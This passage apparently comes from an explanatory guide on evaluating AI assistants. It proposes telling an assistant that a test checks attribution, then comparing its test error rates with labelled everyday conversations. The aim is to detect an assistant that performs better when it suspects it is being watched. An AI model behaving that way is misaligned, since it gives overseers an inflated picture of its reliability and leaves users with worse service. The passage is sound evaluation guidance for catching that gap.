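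The developer can also repeat some of the tests with an added line telling the assistant that they test attribution. If errors drop sharply, the assistant can do better when it thinks someone is checking. It may have suspected a check in the ordinary tests too, which would make those results too good. The developer should then label a random sample of everyday conversations by the same procedure. If the assistant leaves out 3% of attributions in tests and 9% in everyday use, the everyday questions may be harder, but users still get the 9% rate.
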